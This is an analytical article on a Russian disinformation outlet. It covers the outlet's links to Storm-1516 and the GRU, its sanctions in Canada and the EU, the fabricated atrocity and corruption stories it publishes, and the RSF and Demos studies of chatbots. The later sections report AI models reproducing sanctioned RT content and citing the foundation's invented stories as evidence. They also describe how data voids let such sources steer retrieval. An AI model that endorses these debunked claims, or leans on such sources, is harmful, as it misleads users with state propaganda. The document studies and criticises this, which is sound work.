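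The evidence suggests that Dougan answered to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin and headed by Valery Korovin. Korovin reportedly wrote to the Russian defence ministry in 2019 to propose an "internet war" against the United States on its own territory. The US Treasury sanctioned him and the centre on 31 December 2024 for directing and subsidising the production of deepfakes (videos or recordings in which software imitates a real person). Microsoft's researchers also believed that the centre directed Storm-1516.

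VIGINUM could not confirm that the centre was directly involved, but it found close links between the people concerned. Korovin and Dougan had appeared at the same events since at least 2021. Dougan had also filmed videos in the centre's Moscow office, which it shared with several of Dugin's other projects.

The link from the centre to the GRU depends mainly on documents that a European intelligence service gave to The Washington Post. According to the documents, Yury Khoroshenky, the suspected GRU officer, sent money to Dougan from April 2022 and met regularly with him and Korovin. VIGINUM found a "Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshyovsky" listed as the centre's deputy director on the programme of a 2022 conference in Moscow. Leaked Russian data contained a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky whose address matched GRU headquarters. This was probably one man using two surnames, since the first name and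 patronymic match, but VIGINUM did not consider his role in Storm-1516 confirmed.

The US Treasury strengthened the case by saying that the GRU had supported the centre's work, but its statement came two months after The Washington Post's article and may draw on some of the same intelligence. In its sanctions decision, the EU wrote only that the centre was "alleged to have worked closely" with the GRU.

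It is therefore well established that people in Russia with ties to the state run Storm-1516, and the GRU likely paid for some of it. The evidence that the state directs the foundation is weaker. Inforos, an outlet attributed to the GRU, has also used the CopyCop network, so it has shared websites with the foundation. But the Prigozhin network and Dugin's circle could cooperate without having the same superior.

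### How many people the stories reach

The number of stories is easier to establish than their effect, but sources disagree about who produced them. Defense One attributes 52 stories between August 2023 and October 2024 to the foundation. PolitiFact gives the same figure but attributes the stories to Storm-1516, as the Clemson researchers themselves did. PolitiFact is almost certainly right, because VIGINUM's separate list of Storm-1516 operations also reaches 52 on 2 October 2024.

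The best figures on the spread of a story attributed to the foundation itself are for the false claim that Zelenska misused Western aid money. According to the Clemson researchers, X users wrote 52,732 posts about it within a week, or 10.6 percent of all posts that week about her or her husband. That is a large share for a false story, and it probably crowded out other discussion of the couple. But some of those posts may have come from paid or fake accounts, and others may have disputed the story.

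View counts are even harder to interpret. Nazari and colleagues counted roughly 45 million views for the X posts they examined in the Moldovan campaign, and thought the true total was probably higher, but few people liked or shared the posts. One video, in which a supposed election worker displayed ballots already marked for Sandu's party, received several million views but only about 10,000 likes. An Ivanka Trump fan account drew 2.4 million of the views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so many viewers may have scrolled past. Sandu's party kept its majority in the election.

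VIGINUM has generally been sceptical of the effectiveness of Russian campaigns. In SGDSN's *Guerre en Ukraine Trois années d’opérations informationnelles russes* (2025), it judged that the campaigns it reviewed had fairly limited reach because of technical mistakes and poor material. It also noted that the founder of one Russian company behind such a campaign seemed to profit from public exposure, which helped him exaggerate his influence. VIGINUM considers Storm-1516, which that review did not cover, an effective operation whose stories regularly receive millions of views, but says that its real impact on public debate is difficult to estimate.

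Linvill similarly thought that Russian influence had played "only a marginal role" in the result of the 2024 US election. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, said it was impossible to tell whether such campaigns changed how people voted. A 2026 paper in Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub Reports* examines the stories the operators later aimed at Hungary's parliamentary vote.

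The debate over American aid to Ukraine provides the best evidence that Storm-1516's stories reached people in power. In late 2023, members of Congress repeated the claim that Zelensky or people close to him had bought two yachts for $75 million. According to VIGINUM, some Western politicians have used the operation's stories to argue for cutting or suspending aid. But many of the Republicans involved already opposed further aid, and Congress approved about $61 billion more for Ukraine in April 2024.

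## How the United States, the European Union and others sanctioned it

Canada sanctioned the foundation first, on 2 February 2023, while Prigozhin was still alive. The European Union followed on 15 July 2025. There is no confirmed American or British listing, although some news outlets have reported that the United States has sanctioned it.

| Jurisdiction | Date | Name used | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
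| Canada | 2 February 2023 | Foundation for the Fight Against Repression | Ban on almost all dealings with it |
| European Union | 15 July 2025 | Foundation to Battle Injustice | Asset freeze and ban on providing it with funds or economic resources |
| Ukraine | Unknown | Foundation for the Fight Against Repression | In a government database, but no confirmed sanctions decree |
| United States | None confirmed | – | – |
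| United Kingdom | None confirmed | – | – |

### Canada and Ukraine

Canada sanctioned the foundation under a literal translation of its Russian name. It is item 274 in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2023), which added 38 people and 16 organisations to a sanctions list for their part in Russian disinformation. Canada added Aleksandr Ionov and the Internet Research Agency to the list on the same day. Anyone in Canada and any Canadian abroad may not deal in the foundation's property, do business with it or provide it with goods or services. Knowingly breaking the ban carries up to five years in prison.

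The Canadian government gave no reasons specific to the foundation. It described the 16 organisations together as "arms-length and state-owned entities" that support platforms for disinformation. It also thought that the people and organisations listed probably had few links with Canada, so the ban probably did the foundation little harm. But the government had other aims, such as signalling its condemnation of Russia and bringing its list closer to those of its allies.

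It is less clear whether Ukraine sanctioned the foundation. OpenSanctions' page *Foundation for the Fight Against Repression* combines Canada's entry with one from a sanctions website run by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, but shows no Ukrainian decree or date. The agency also collected names that Ukraine's allies had sanctioned, so its entry may just repeat Canada's.

### The European Union's listing

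The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) added the foundation to a sanctions list that member states had created in October 2024 in response to Russia's "destabilising activities". It also added nine people and five other organisations, including Simeon Boikov, the BRICS Journalists Association and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. It did not list Oksana Vovk.

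To meet the EU's legal test, the organisation must be involved in, support or benefit from "actions or policies attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation" that threaten democracy, stability or security in the EU or elsewhere. Those actions or policies must also use one of several methods, which range from sabotage and election interference to "information manipulation and interference". Colneric and Miron (2025), in *Legal Opinion*, note that the test originally required "coordinated" manipulation, but the Council dropped this word in May 2025. Two months later the Council still accused the foundation of coordinated manipulation, although the test no longer required coordination.

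The Council's reasons concern the foundation's founder, its campaigns and its help for Storm-1516. They bear directly on manipulation, but the published case is weakest on any ties to the Russian government. The foundation's entry mentions no ministry, intelligence service or payment, whereas the Council alleges in its entry for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise that the GRU funded the center. The Council did not have to prove that the state gives the foundation orders, because supporting a government policy is enough.

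The listing obliges banks and others in the EU to freeze any assets the foundation has there. It also bans providing the foundation with funds or "economic resources", directly or indirectly, though national authorities can allow exceptions for costs such as lawyers' fees. The rules apply across the EU and to EU citizens abroad. EU sanctions normally also cover business that foreign companies do in the EU.

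The foundation has no known assets in the EU, so the listing probably matters most to Europeans who might work with it. A French news outlet that took the foundation's money for a campaign, as it proposed in 2021, would now be dealing with frozen funds. But the listing does not require anyone to block the foundation's website, and the foundation kept publishing there.

In October 2025 the Council extended the sanctions regime to 9 October 2026. The foundation's listing remains in force after that date only if the Council extends the regime again, as it usually does with sanctions on Russia.

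### The United States and the United Kingdom

The reports of an American listing may stem from the US Treasury's sanctions of 3 March 2022 on what it called Prigozhin's "network". The Treasury sanctioned Prigozhin again, along with his wife, son and daughter, three companies his son controlled, and United World International, a website belonging to his influence organisation. The foundation does not appear in the announcement under any translation of its name. When the Treasury sanctioned Ionov that July, it mentioned the foundation only as an organisation he wanted to work with, though someone reading quickly could mistake this for a listing.

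The sanctions on Prigozhin may still have affected the foundation indirectly. Americans could not provide money, goods or services for his benefit, so working with an organisation he financed would have been legally risky. The sanctions also applied automatically to any organisation of which he owned at least 50 percent. This rule probably did not cover the foundation, since a foundation normally has no owners.

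Sanctions databases also suggest that the United States has not listed the foundation, although its different names make them harder to search. Base's *Foundation to Battle Injustice* (2026), a page from a sanctions-screening service, showed no match in April 2026 on the Treasury's main sanctions list or on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American lists. But the page gives only the English name and eight translations from the EU's listing, so this does not rule out an American listing under the Russian name.

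OpenSanctions' record for the "Foundation for the Fight Against Repression" includes the Russian and Ukrainian names and cites Canadian and Ukrainian sources, but no American ones. The record is undated and may be old. Together with the Treasury's announcements, it makes an American listing unlikely, though one could exist under another translation of the name.

The same problem could mislead a company trying to obey the law. The five sanctions lists on which Base records the foundation all go back to one EU decision. Two are EU lists, two belong to EU members France and Belgium, and the last belongs to Monaco, which copies EU asset freezes. Base nevertheless describes the five listings as a sign of "broad international consensus". Canada's listing, which was a separate decision, is missing, presumably because the database treats the "Foundation for the Fight Against Repression" as another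 organisation.

The official sanctions entries do little to help identify the foundation. The EU's entry omits the Russian name, and Canada's omits both the Russian name and the web address. The EU's translations of the name also differ, and the Croatian version means "Foundation for the Fight Against Discrimination".

The United Kingdom has sanctioned Aleksandr Dugin, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the "Foundation for the Support and Protection of the Rights of Compatriots Living Abroad". The last is a different Russian organisation from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, though the two could be confused.

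British law also provides for "Internet Services Sanctions", which would affect a website more than an asset freeze would. They require internet providers, social media companies and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep users away from a sanctioned person's sites and content. The UK Government's *Sanctions Notice Russia 13 July 2026* (2026) imposes them on at least one person.

### Asset freezes and broadcasting bans

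The EU has frozen the foundation's assets, which restricts its money and dealings, but has not banned its articles in the way it banned RT and Sputnik, the Russian state media outlets. A broadcasting ban restricts content whether or not anyone pays for it. Nilsson-Julien's headline correctly calls the foundation an "EU-sanctioned outlet", but readers could take that to mean its articles are banned.

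The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ban forbids "operators" to broadcast the outlets' content or help others do so. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), "broadcast" covers any way of distributing content, including on a website, and the ban also applies to search engines, social media and hosting companies. Journalists may still use extracts to inform their audience objectively.

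The European Commission's list of banned outlets now extends well beyond RT and Sputnik and includes RIA FAN, the Federal News Agency that belonged to Prigozhin's Patriot Group. The foundation does not appear to be on the list. The EU has also acted against "mirror" sites that republish banned outlets' content, but those measures would not cover a site that republishes the foundation's articles.

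In July 2025, the Council of the European Union put the foundation on its asset-freeze list. It could have chosen a broadcasting ban, which *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/963* (2025) had added to the same regime in May, with a separate list of outlets. The Council did not explain its choice, but the broadcasting ban is meant for media under the "permanent control of the Russian leadership", which would be hard to show for the foundation on the public evidence.

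### Whether the rules reach AI companies

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Case C-67/25* (2026) makes it more likely that the broadcasting bans apply to AI companies. German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT videos on a blog four times in 2023. The blog was free to read, but readers had donated about €60,000. A German court asked whether someone who lived on donations could be an "operator".

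On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the banned content available to the public, regardless of whether they earn money from it or how much they post. This is broader than earlier official guidance. For example, Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board had written in *Russia Hybrid Threats Regime* that the ban in the sanctions regime that covers the foundation applied to bloggers and influencers who gained economically from the content.

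An AI company whose chatbot fetches an RT article and reproduces it for a user in the EU seems to fit the court's definition. The Commission already applies the ban to search engines, and summarising an article goes further than linking to it. The company could reply that its chatbot paraphrases the article, or cites it to correct it, as a journalist might. The Commission's guidance does not mention chatbots, and the judgment was not about AI.

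The case is weaker for an AI company that cites the foundation, because a breach would require providing the foundation with funds or an economic resource. Paying for the right to use its articles would clearly break the rules, but a free citation is harder to judge. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a different sanctions regime with a similar freeze argue that distributing a listed person's videos or music "creates visibility" and can help that person earn money, so it "can amount to" providing economic resources even if the distributor charges nothing.

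A citation alone probably does not breach the asset freeze, though a court could decide otherwise. The Commission's reasoning might cover a chatbot that sends readers to the foundation's website, but the Commission was addressing performers who sell recordings and concert tickets, and the foundation is not known to earn anything from its readers. The Commission's guidance is also not binding, and in the RT case the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected part of it for adding a condition that was not in the law.

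### The Reporters Without Borders investigation

In September 2026 the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reported on how six chatbots handled requests for banned Russian media. In June and August it had asked them for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The fullest account is in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

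According to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised the outlets' articles in detail, with headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, sometimes after finding web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. They did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout.

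RSF took Meta AI's refusal as proof that AI companies can comply with the sanctions. This is convincing for requests that name a banned outlet, since a company can check outlets and web addresses against a list, but less so for questions about a supposed event, because the chatbot may find the same story on an unlisted website. RSF's tests also provide little evidence of how often chatbots use banned media when users don't ask for them.

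Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology and journalism desk, said the sanctions were "failing to achieve their objective". RSF asked the EU to investigate whether OpenAI was meeting its obligations to prevent "systemic" disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and to open infringement proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them.

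The demand concerning OpenAI seems to rest on both the sanctions and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Act could matter more for the foundation's articles than the asset freeze does, because companies must reduce such risks whether or not the author is on a sanctions list.

### The free-expression objection

Critics argue that governments should not punish people without a trial for what they publish. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned several German journalists under the regime that now covers the foundation. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, called this "an open attack on the freedom of the press". The site is openly partisan, but the penalties are severe for someone living in Europe, since a listed person loses access to their bank account without a criminal conviction.

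Two members of the European Parliament commissioned Colneric and Miron to examine whether such sanctions on individuals are lawful. Colneric and Miron point out that the legal texts do not define disinformation. The Council therefore has wide discretion over whom to list, under criteria it wrote itself. A listed person can ask the EU courts to overturn the decision, but only after the asset freeze has taken effect.

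The EU says the measures respect the right to free expression in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. In its May 2025 decision, the Council of the European Union argued that banned outlets can still carry out research and interviews in the EU, and that the broadcasting bans will end when Russia and the outlets stop their propaganda. The EU's General Court accepted similar reasoning in July 2022, when it rejected RT France's challenge to the original ban. But an organisation under an asset freeze benefits less from the freedom to do research, because nobody in the EU may pay for that research.

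The 2026 judgment on the RT videos makes the objection more pressing, because prosecutors can now pursue an unpaid blogger over a single post. In Germany the offence carries a prison sentence of three months to five years. The court was asked only what "operator" means, so it did not decide whether such a punishment would be proportionate.

As RSF's position shows, not all defenders of press freedom oppose the bans. The objection is also weaker for the foundation than for a German journalist, because the foundation works from Russia and Europeans can still legally read its website. Deliberately inventing crimes has a weaker claim to protection than expressing an unpopular opinion. But without the Council's evidence, the public has to rely on journalists and researchers to check the foundation's stories.

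## The kinds of stories it publishes

Most of the foundation's stories accuse a government or its leaders of serious crimes. The accusations fall roughly into four kinds: atrocities by Ukraine, corruption among Ukraine's leaders, abuses by Western governments and armies, and censorship or persecution in the West. A single story may combine two of these.

### What the foundation accuses people of

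A video circulating by September 2025 accused Ukraine of using orphans, disabled people and elderly civilians to clear landmines. It carried the foundation's logo and had more than 10 million views on X, according to *Pro-Kremlin operation weaponises investigative media to claim Ukraine uses orphans to clear* (Jones, 2025). The video attributed the claim to Bellingcat, an investigative outlet known for its work with satellite images, and showed a screenshot of a Bellingcat article. The article is real, but it is about staff of the Halo Trust, a mine-clearing charity.

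According to the video, the Bellingcat journalist Galen Reich had also interviewed Galyna Polyakova, who runs a Ukrainian charity for the elderly. She had supposedly accused the government of taking people from hospital wards to the minefields. Polyakova told Euronews that the video was a "lie" and that she had never spoken to a Bellingcat journalist. Bellingcat also denied any connection with the story.

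An article of 29 July 2025 combined claims of atrocity and corruption, accusing Zelensky and his close circle of profiting from disabled veterans and taking part in their "extermination". gnidaproject lists the story as fake and identifies its supposed expert as Simeon Boikov, the blogger living in the Russian consulate in Sydney. Boikov had no obvious way of knowing how Ukraine treats its veterans.

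The 2023 accusation that French soldiers kidnapped children in Niger belongs to the third kind, along with several stories about Germany. In early January 2025, a video under the foundation's name showed "testimony" from a supposed manager of the Kit Kat Club, a Berlin nightclub. gnidaproject thinks the video was most likely part of Russian interference in the German election that February. The foundation has also claimed that the German government plans to legalise paedophilia, which Jones calls unfounded. The claim may distort a real change in the law. In 2024 Germany kept sexual acts with children a crime but lowered the minimum sentence for possessing images of child abuse, partly to spare parents and teachers who had passed on an image to raise the alarm.

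In late June 2025, another video alleged a crackdown on journalists in Moldova, which has a pro-Western government. gnidaproject lists it as fake too. But Moldova had a real dispute over press freedom that the video's makers could exploit. Since 2022 the authorities had suspended the licences of several television channels, which they accused of spreading Russian disinformation. A human-rights group could have used evidence to criticise the suspensions.

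Some stories fit none of the four kinds. In the summer of 2025 the foundation targeted Armenia, whose government was moving away from Russia. One article accused the speaker of the Armenian parliament of creating a paedophile network for senior officials, and a video presented invented testimony about forced evictions in the province of Tavush.

The foundation also seems to accuse its targets of things that Russia has done. A video from about 1 June 2025 featured a supposed Ukrainian journalist said to have died of injuries inflicted by Ukrainian soldiers. gnidaproject suggests that the video was a response to the case of Viktoriia Roshchyna, a Ukrainian journalist who died in Russian custody in 2024 after being tortured. Russia returned her body as that of an "unidentified man", with several organs missing. The first reports of this appeared about a month before the video. The Niger accusation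 may have had a similar origin, since the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. In both cases the timing is consistent with this motive but does not prove it.

The videos are harder to attribute than the articles. gnidaproject found that the videos usually had no counterpart on the foundation's website and spread through the same accounts as Storm-1516's stories. The main evidence that the foundation made them is therefore its logo and the people who shared them. Storm-1516's operators could have made some of them and added the logo.

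### The story about soldiers' bodies

One story Demos used to test AI models is that Ukraine processes the bodies of its dead soldiers into meat products, which supposedly go to army warehouses near the front and to Ukrainian retail chains. An OpenAI model cited a foundation article as evidence for this, but Nilsson-Julien, who reported the answer, mentions no factory, brand, named worker or laboratory test.

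If human meat were on sale in Ukrainian shops, the foundation would only have to buy some and send it to a laboratory abroad to prove it. Food inspectors can usually tell from DNA which animals a processed product contains. In 2013, Irish inspectors exposed a Europe-wide fraud by finding horse DNA in beefburgers.

The supposed scheme also has no sensible motive. Ukraine produces more than two million tonnes of meat a year and exports large amounts of poultry. Even thousands of bodies would add less than a hundredth of one percent to that supply. For that, the government would risk a revolt by its own army and need drivers, butchers, and warehouse and shop staff to keep quiet.

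Ukraine has also worked to recover its dead. Under an agreement with Russia, it brought home 6,057 bodies between 11 and 16 June 2025 to identify the remains and give the soldiers a proper commemoration, according to Spravdi's *How Russia manipulates the issue of repatriating the bodies of fallen Ukrainian* (2025). Spravdi is a Ukrainian government centre that responds to Russian propaganda, so it has an interest in presenting the exchange as a success, but Russia announced the transfers as well. A government could in theory recover some bodies and abuse others, so the exchange does not disprove the story, but it makes the story less plausible because families waiting for a body have reason to ask where it went.

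Other Russian fakes have used the same theme, though nobody has attributed them to the foundation. Ukrinform's *‘Bio laboratories’ in Odesa* describes an "investigation" by unnamed "Ukrainian journalists", who said that a research institute in Odesa was selling soldiers' "biomaterial" abroad, burning the remains and telling relatives that the men were missing. It included a street address, a professor's name and a photograph of body bags in a truck, which was actually from Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. Another fake, a staged video, appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers burning their comrades in "mobile crematoriums". According to Detector Media's *Poorly Staged Video About Alleged “Mobile Crematoriums”*, the video contained no verifiable information, not even where it was filmed.

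The idea dates back to at least April 1917, when British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat and pig feed. The reports relied partly on the German word *Kadaver*, which normally means an animal carcass. The British government did not publicly accept that the story was baseless until 1925.

### The story about cryptocurrency and power cuts

In the other story, Zelensky's circle is mining so much cryptocurrency that Ukraine is running out of electricity. Mining means running specialised computers that compete to process transactions in a currency such as bitcoin and earn new coins in return. The computers use a lot of power, so the story is less absurd than the one about meat. Ukraine does have illegal mining farms that steal electricity, and the police have closed some of them.

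The evidence for the claim is what Nilsson-Julien calls an "alleged months-long investigation" by the foundation. A serious investigation would need to show where the machines are, how much power they draw and who owns them. Grid operator records could establish the power use, and company or property records might establish ownership. Nilsson-Julien mentions none of this evidence in her account of the claim, which she says recurs among pro-Kremlin sources.

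Ukraine is short of power mainly because Russia has systematically attacked its power stations and substations since October 2022. Russia's defence ministry has repeatedly announced such strikes, saying that the targets supplied Ukraine's arms industry. Russian troops have also occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, since March 2022. It used to provide about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

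In the spring of 2024 alone, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine had needed at the previous winter's peak. That year the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, over attacks on the power system.

The mining operation would have to draw 9 gigawatts to have a similar effect, around half of the estimated power use of all the world's bitcoin miners. A modern bitcoin-mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so this would take more than 2.5 million machines. A big but more believable farm of 14,000 machines would draw about 50 megawatts, less than 0.3 percent of Ukraine's peak demand. That could worsen a local shortage but could not cause a national one.

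The story also gains plausibility from a real scandal. In November 2025, Ukraine's anti-corruption investigators accused several people, including Timur Mindich, a former business partner of Zelensky, of taking kickbacks from suppliers to Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. The suspected scheme was worth about $100 million, and two ministers lost their jobs. Readers who remember these allegations may find it easy to believe that people close to the president were mining bitcoin as well. But the alleged kickbacks were on contracts and would not explain blackouts across the country.

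### How the stories are written

The foundation's articles imitate the reports of real human-rights groups. Miller says that many statistics, few expressions of doubt and invented chains of attribution help to make its material look authoritative. In the landmine video, for example, the foundation cited Bellingcat, which had supposedly relied on satellite images and the head of a charity. A video of 6 August 2025 accused Zelensky of hiring a hitman to kill his intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, and credited the discovery to the American historian Anne Applebaum. She said the story was fake.

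The phrase "months-long investigation" describes how long the work took but not what anyone did. The dramatic details come from anonymous insiders and witnesses. Human-rights groups also use anonymous witnesses, often because naming them would put them in danger, so anonymity alone is not a sign of fabrication. But a careful group will usually say how many people it interviewed, compare their accounts with medical records or satellite images, and ask the accused for a response. Another investigator can then check the same place or records.

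The stories also use precise figures to suggest careful research. Readers could check the foundation's 2021 figure for people shot by American police against newspapers' counts, but nobody keeps an independent count of the bodies allegedly delivered to a meat factory. A writer can therefore choose any number for such a story, and a precise one may look better researched than a round one.

The foundation also chooses stories about people a human-rights group might defend, such as orphans, disabled veterans and evicted villagers. Doubting these stories can therefore feel like indifference to the victims.

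Its supposed experts often belong to the network that spreads its stories. Boikov is one example, and Chay Bowes, who commented on the accusation against the Armenian speaker, is another. Jones also notes that the foundation recruits influencers to amplify its reports. An influencer who comments in an article can therefore share it as if it were someone else's work.

### Why the stories are hard to refute

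Fact-checkers can disprove a fake fastest when it uses a real person, organization or image. Jones could ask Bellingcat and Polyakova about the landmine video, and Ukrinform could trace the photograph from Bucha. When a story relies on an unnamed insider at an unnamed factory, fact-checkers have nobody to contact and no image to trace. The foundation's more careful stories are therefore harder to disprove than its boldest ones, even when their evidence is no better.

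To disprove the meat story completely, journalists would have to show that no factory anywhere in Ukraine has done what the foundation alleges. They cannot inspect every factory, and in wartime they cannot freely visit army warehouses near the front. The Ukrainian government can deny the story, but readers who already think it capable of such a crime will expect it to lie. It is more reasonable to ask the foundation for proof, as one would with any accuser, and to reject the story without it, though this makes a less satisfying article than exposing a forged photograph.

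Someone can also invent a dozen claims for one long article in an afternoon, while a fact-checker may need days to check each of them. Newsrooms have to choose what to check, and many wait until a rumour has spread widely before they write about it. The landmine video was a more obvious choice than a little-read article on the foundation's own website, because it had millions of views and used the name of a respected outlet.

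Reputable outlets may also ignore such stories because a correction has to repeat the accusation to many readers who have not heard it before. Carl Miller told Nilsson-Julien that the claims do not belong "in any sort of mainstream discourse". Ignoring them was sensible when people mainly got their news from newspapers and television. It works less well with search engines and chatbots, because someone who looks up the story may find little besides the foundation's article. Lawfare calls this gap a "data void".

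### How Demos chose its fifty claims

Demos took 50 claims, which it calls narratives, from ten of the foundation's articles and turned them into questions for AI models. Miller told Nilsson-Julien that the chosen claims were "lurid". Neither her article nor Miller's summary explains how the team picked the ten articles or what it left out. Dividing an article into claims also involves judgement, since the same accusation can count as one claim or several.

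Fifty claims from ten articles tell us less than one claim from each of fifty articles would. If an AI system easily finds one of the articles, it will probably find it for most of the claims in it. Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size. With five claims per article on average, it is roughly

50 / (1 + 4ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are for claims from the same article. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the sample is worth the full 50 claims. At 0.5 it is worth about 17, and at 1 it is worth only ten. The true value for the Demos study is unknown, but it is probably well above zero. Asking more questions about the same claims does not solve the problem.

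Ten articles are also a small part of what the foundation has published since 2021. gnidaproject lists three articles between 29 July and 29 August 2025, and at that pace ten would take little more than three months. A sample of articles leaves out the videos that never appeared on the website, including some of the most widely seen stories.

Choosing lurid claims could bias the results in either direction. Few other websites discuss human meat in Ukrainian shops, so an AI system searching for that claim is more likely to find the foundation's article than when it searches for a familiar subject. But a model may also be more likely to reject the claim because it sounds absurd. The real cases of American police violence that the foundation exaggerated might be harder for a model to handle, since a good answer would have to accept part of the story and correct the rest.

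flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the study, also objects that the researchers wrote all the questions themselves. Researchers who test AI models normally do, but it means that the questions, like the claims, reflect the team's choices and not what ordinary users ask. The sample can show whether AI models will cite the foundation on some of its most extreme stories. It cannot show how often they would do so across the foundation's whole output, and a random selection of articles from each year would have been a better basis for that estimate.

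## How five AI models answered questions based on its articles

In July 2026 Miller and colleagues published a study in which they asked five AI models about the foundation's stories. About one in six of the 3,000 answers served the foundation's aims, and slightly more than half rejected or debunked the claim in question.

### The models and the questions

Demos tested one model each from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Nilsson-Julien identifies four of them as GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Small 3.2. The fifth was a Claude model, but she does not give the version. Miller calls all five "frontier" models, a term for the most capable systems of the day. That description is generous, because GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 are among their companies' cheaper, faster models and came out in the spring and early summer of 2025, about a year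 before the report.

The team wrote its questions in English, German and French but not Russian, which makes sense in a study of what Western readers might see.

The team tested five models on 50 claims in three languages, which makes 750 combinations. It collected 3,000 answers, so each model presumably answered four times on each claim in each language. Neither Miller's summary nor Nilsson-Julien's article makes clear whether the team repeated the same question four times or worded it in four ways. Repeating the same question would show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not whether the result depends on the wording.

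That variation can be large. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers reported no evidence of the capture, while others presented it as fact. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues put the same questions to four chatbots several times. Three of them changed their position on a false claim in only 3 to 4 percent of comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Demos also tested, did so in 17 percent.

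The models in the Demos test probably had web search on, at least for much of it. Miller presents the study as a test of what models retrieve, and says the answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links. A model working only from its training often garbles or invents web addresses, so it would struggle to produce that many. The number of answers that cited this content could be higher or lower than 437, because one answer may cite several pages and hundreds of answers may cite the same page.

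### What the three classes mean

Demos sorted the answers into three classes. The counts below follow from the published percentages, with the last row as the remainder.

| How the answer handled the claim | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Served the foundation's aims | 16.6% | 498 |
| Engaged with the topic without disclosing the sanctioned source | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim | About 52% | About 1,575 |

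Nilsson-Julien describes two answers in detail, both from the first class. In one, GPT-4.1 mini cited a foundation article as evidence for the story about soldiers' bodies. In the other, Mistral Small 3.2 supported the cryptocurrency story, citing the foundation's supposed investigation and describing a "link between the critical state of Ukraine's energy system" and the activities of senior officials. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the British newspaper The Observer's report on the study, reports that the model placed the cryptocurrency mining at state power stations.

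These are outright endorsements, but the class also includes answers that repeated a claim uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of a debate. For example, an answer would presumably count if it said that some investigators allege a trade in human meat while Ukraine denies it. Demos has good reason to include such answers, because an accusation with no evidence gains credibility when it is presented as one side of a debate. But the published total does not separate the two kinds, so it is unclear how many of the 498 answers told the user that a false story was true.

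The definition also makes the result harder to compare with those of other studies. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim. They did not count about ten answers that cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, among "conflicting reports", but Demos might well have.

The middle class is the hardest to interpret. Nilsson-Julien writes that these 927 answers addressed the topic but left users unaware that they drew on a sanctioned source. Repeating details from a foundation article without disclosing where they came from is a serious failure. But a model might also answer a question about Ukraine's power cuts with accurate information from other sources and never mention the foundation. If Demos put answers like that in the middle class, leaving out the sanctions did no harm. The brief descriptions of the class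 could cover both kinds of answer, so it would go too far to add it to the first class and say that nearly half of the answers failed.

OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released their models before the EU sanctioned the foundation on 15 July 2025, so the original training could not have included the listing. The models' answers could have mentioned it only if a search found a page about it. Researchers had connected the foundation to Prigozhin and Storm-1516 well before the sanctions, so a careful answer could have warned the reader about the source without mentioning them.

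Even the third class covers a range of answers. Nilsson-Julien describes them as rejecting or debunking false claims "in some way", which could mean anything from a brief expression of disbelief to a full explanation of why the story is false. It is unclear from the short accounts of the study whether people or software sorted the answers, or how often two judges agreed. Because the classes are so broad, a few borderline decisions repeated over thousands of answers could noticeably change the share in each class.

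Miller and Nilsson-Julien give only totals for all five models and all three languages. If Demos divided the test evenly, each model gave 600 answers and each language accounted for 1,000. The researchers say all five models cited the foundation favourably, but this requires only one such answer from each. In the most extreme case, four models could have given one answer each in the first class and the fifth the other 494, a failure rate of 82 percent. The real results were surely less lopsided, but the models may still have differed widely. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation.

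### Questions written from the false claims

The main criticism of the study comes from flyingpenguin, who says Demos showed only that, about one time in six, a chatbot will go along with "leading questions about made-up stories". A leading question assumes that the claim is true. For the cryptocurrency story, an example would be asking how much power Zelensky's associates use to mine bitcoin, which a model can answer correctly only by rejecting the premise. Asking whether they mine bitcoin mentions the claim without assuming it, and asking why Ukraine is short of electricity gives a model little reason to find the foundation's article.

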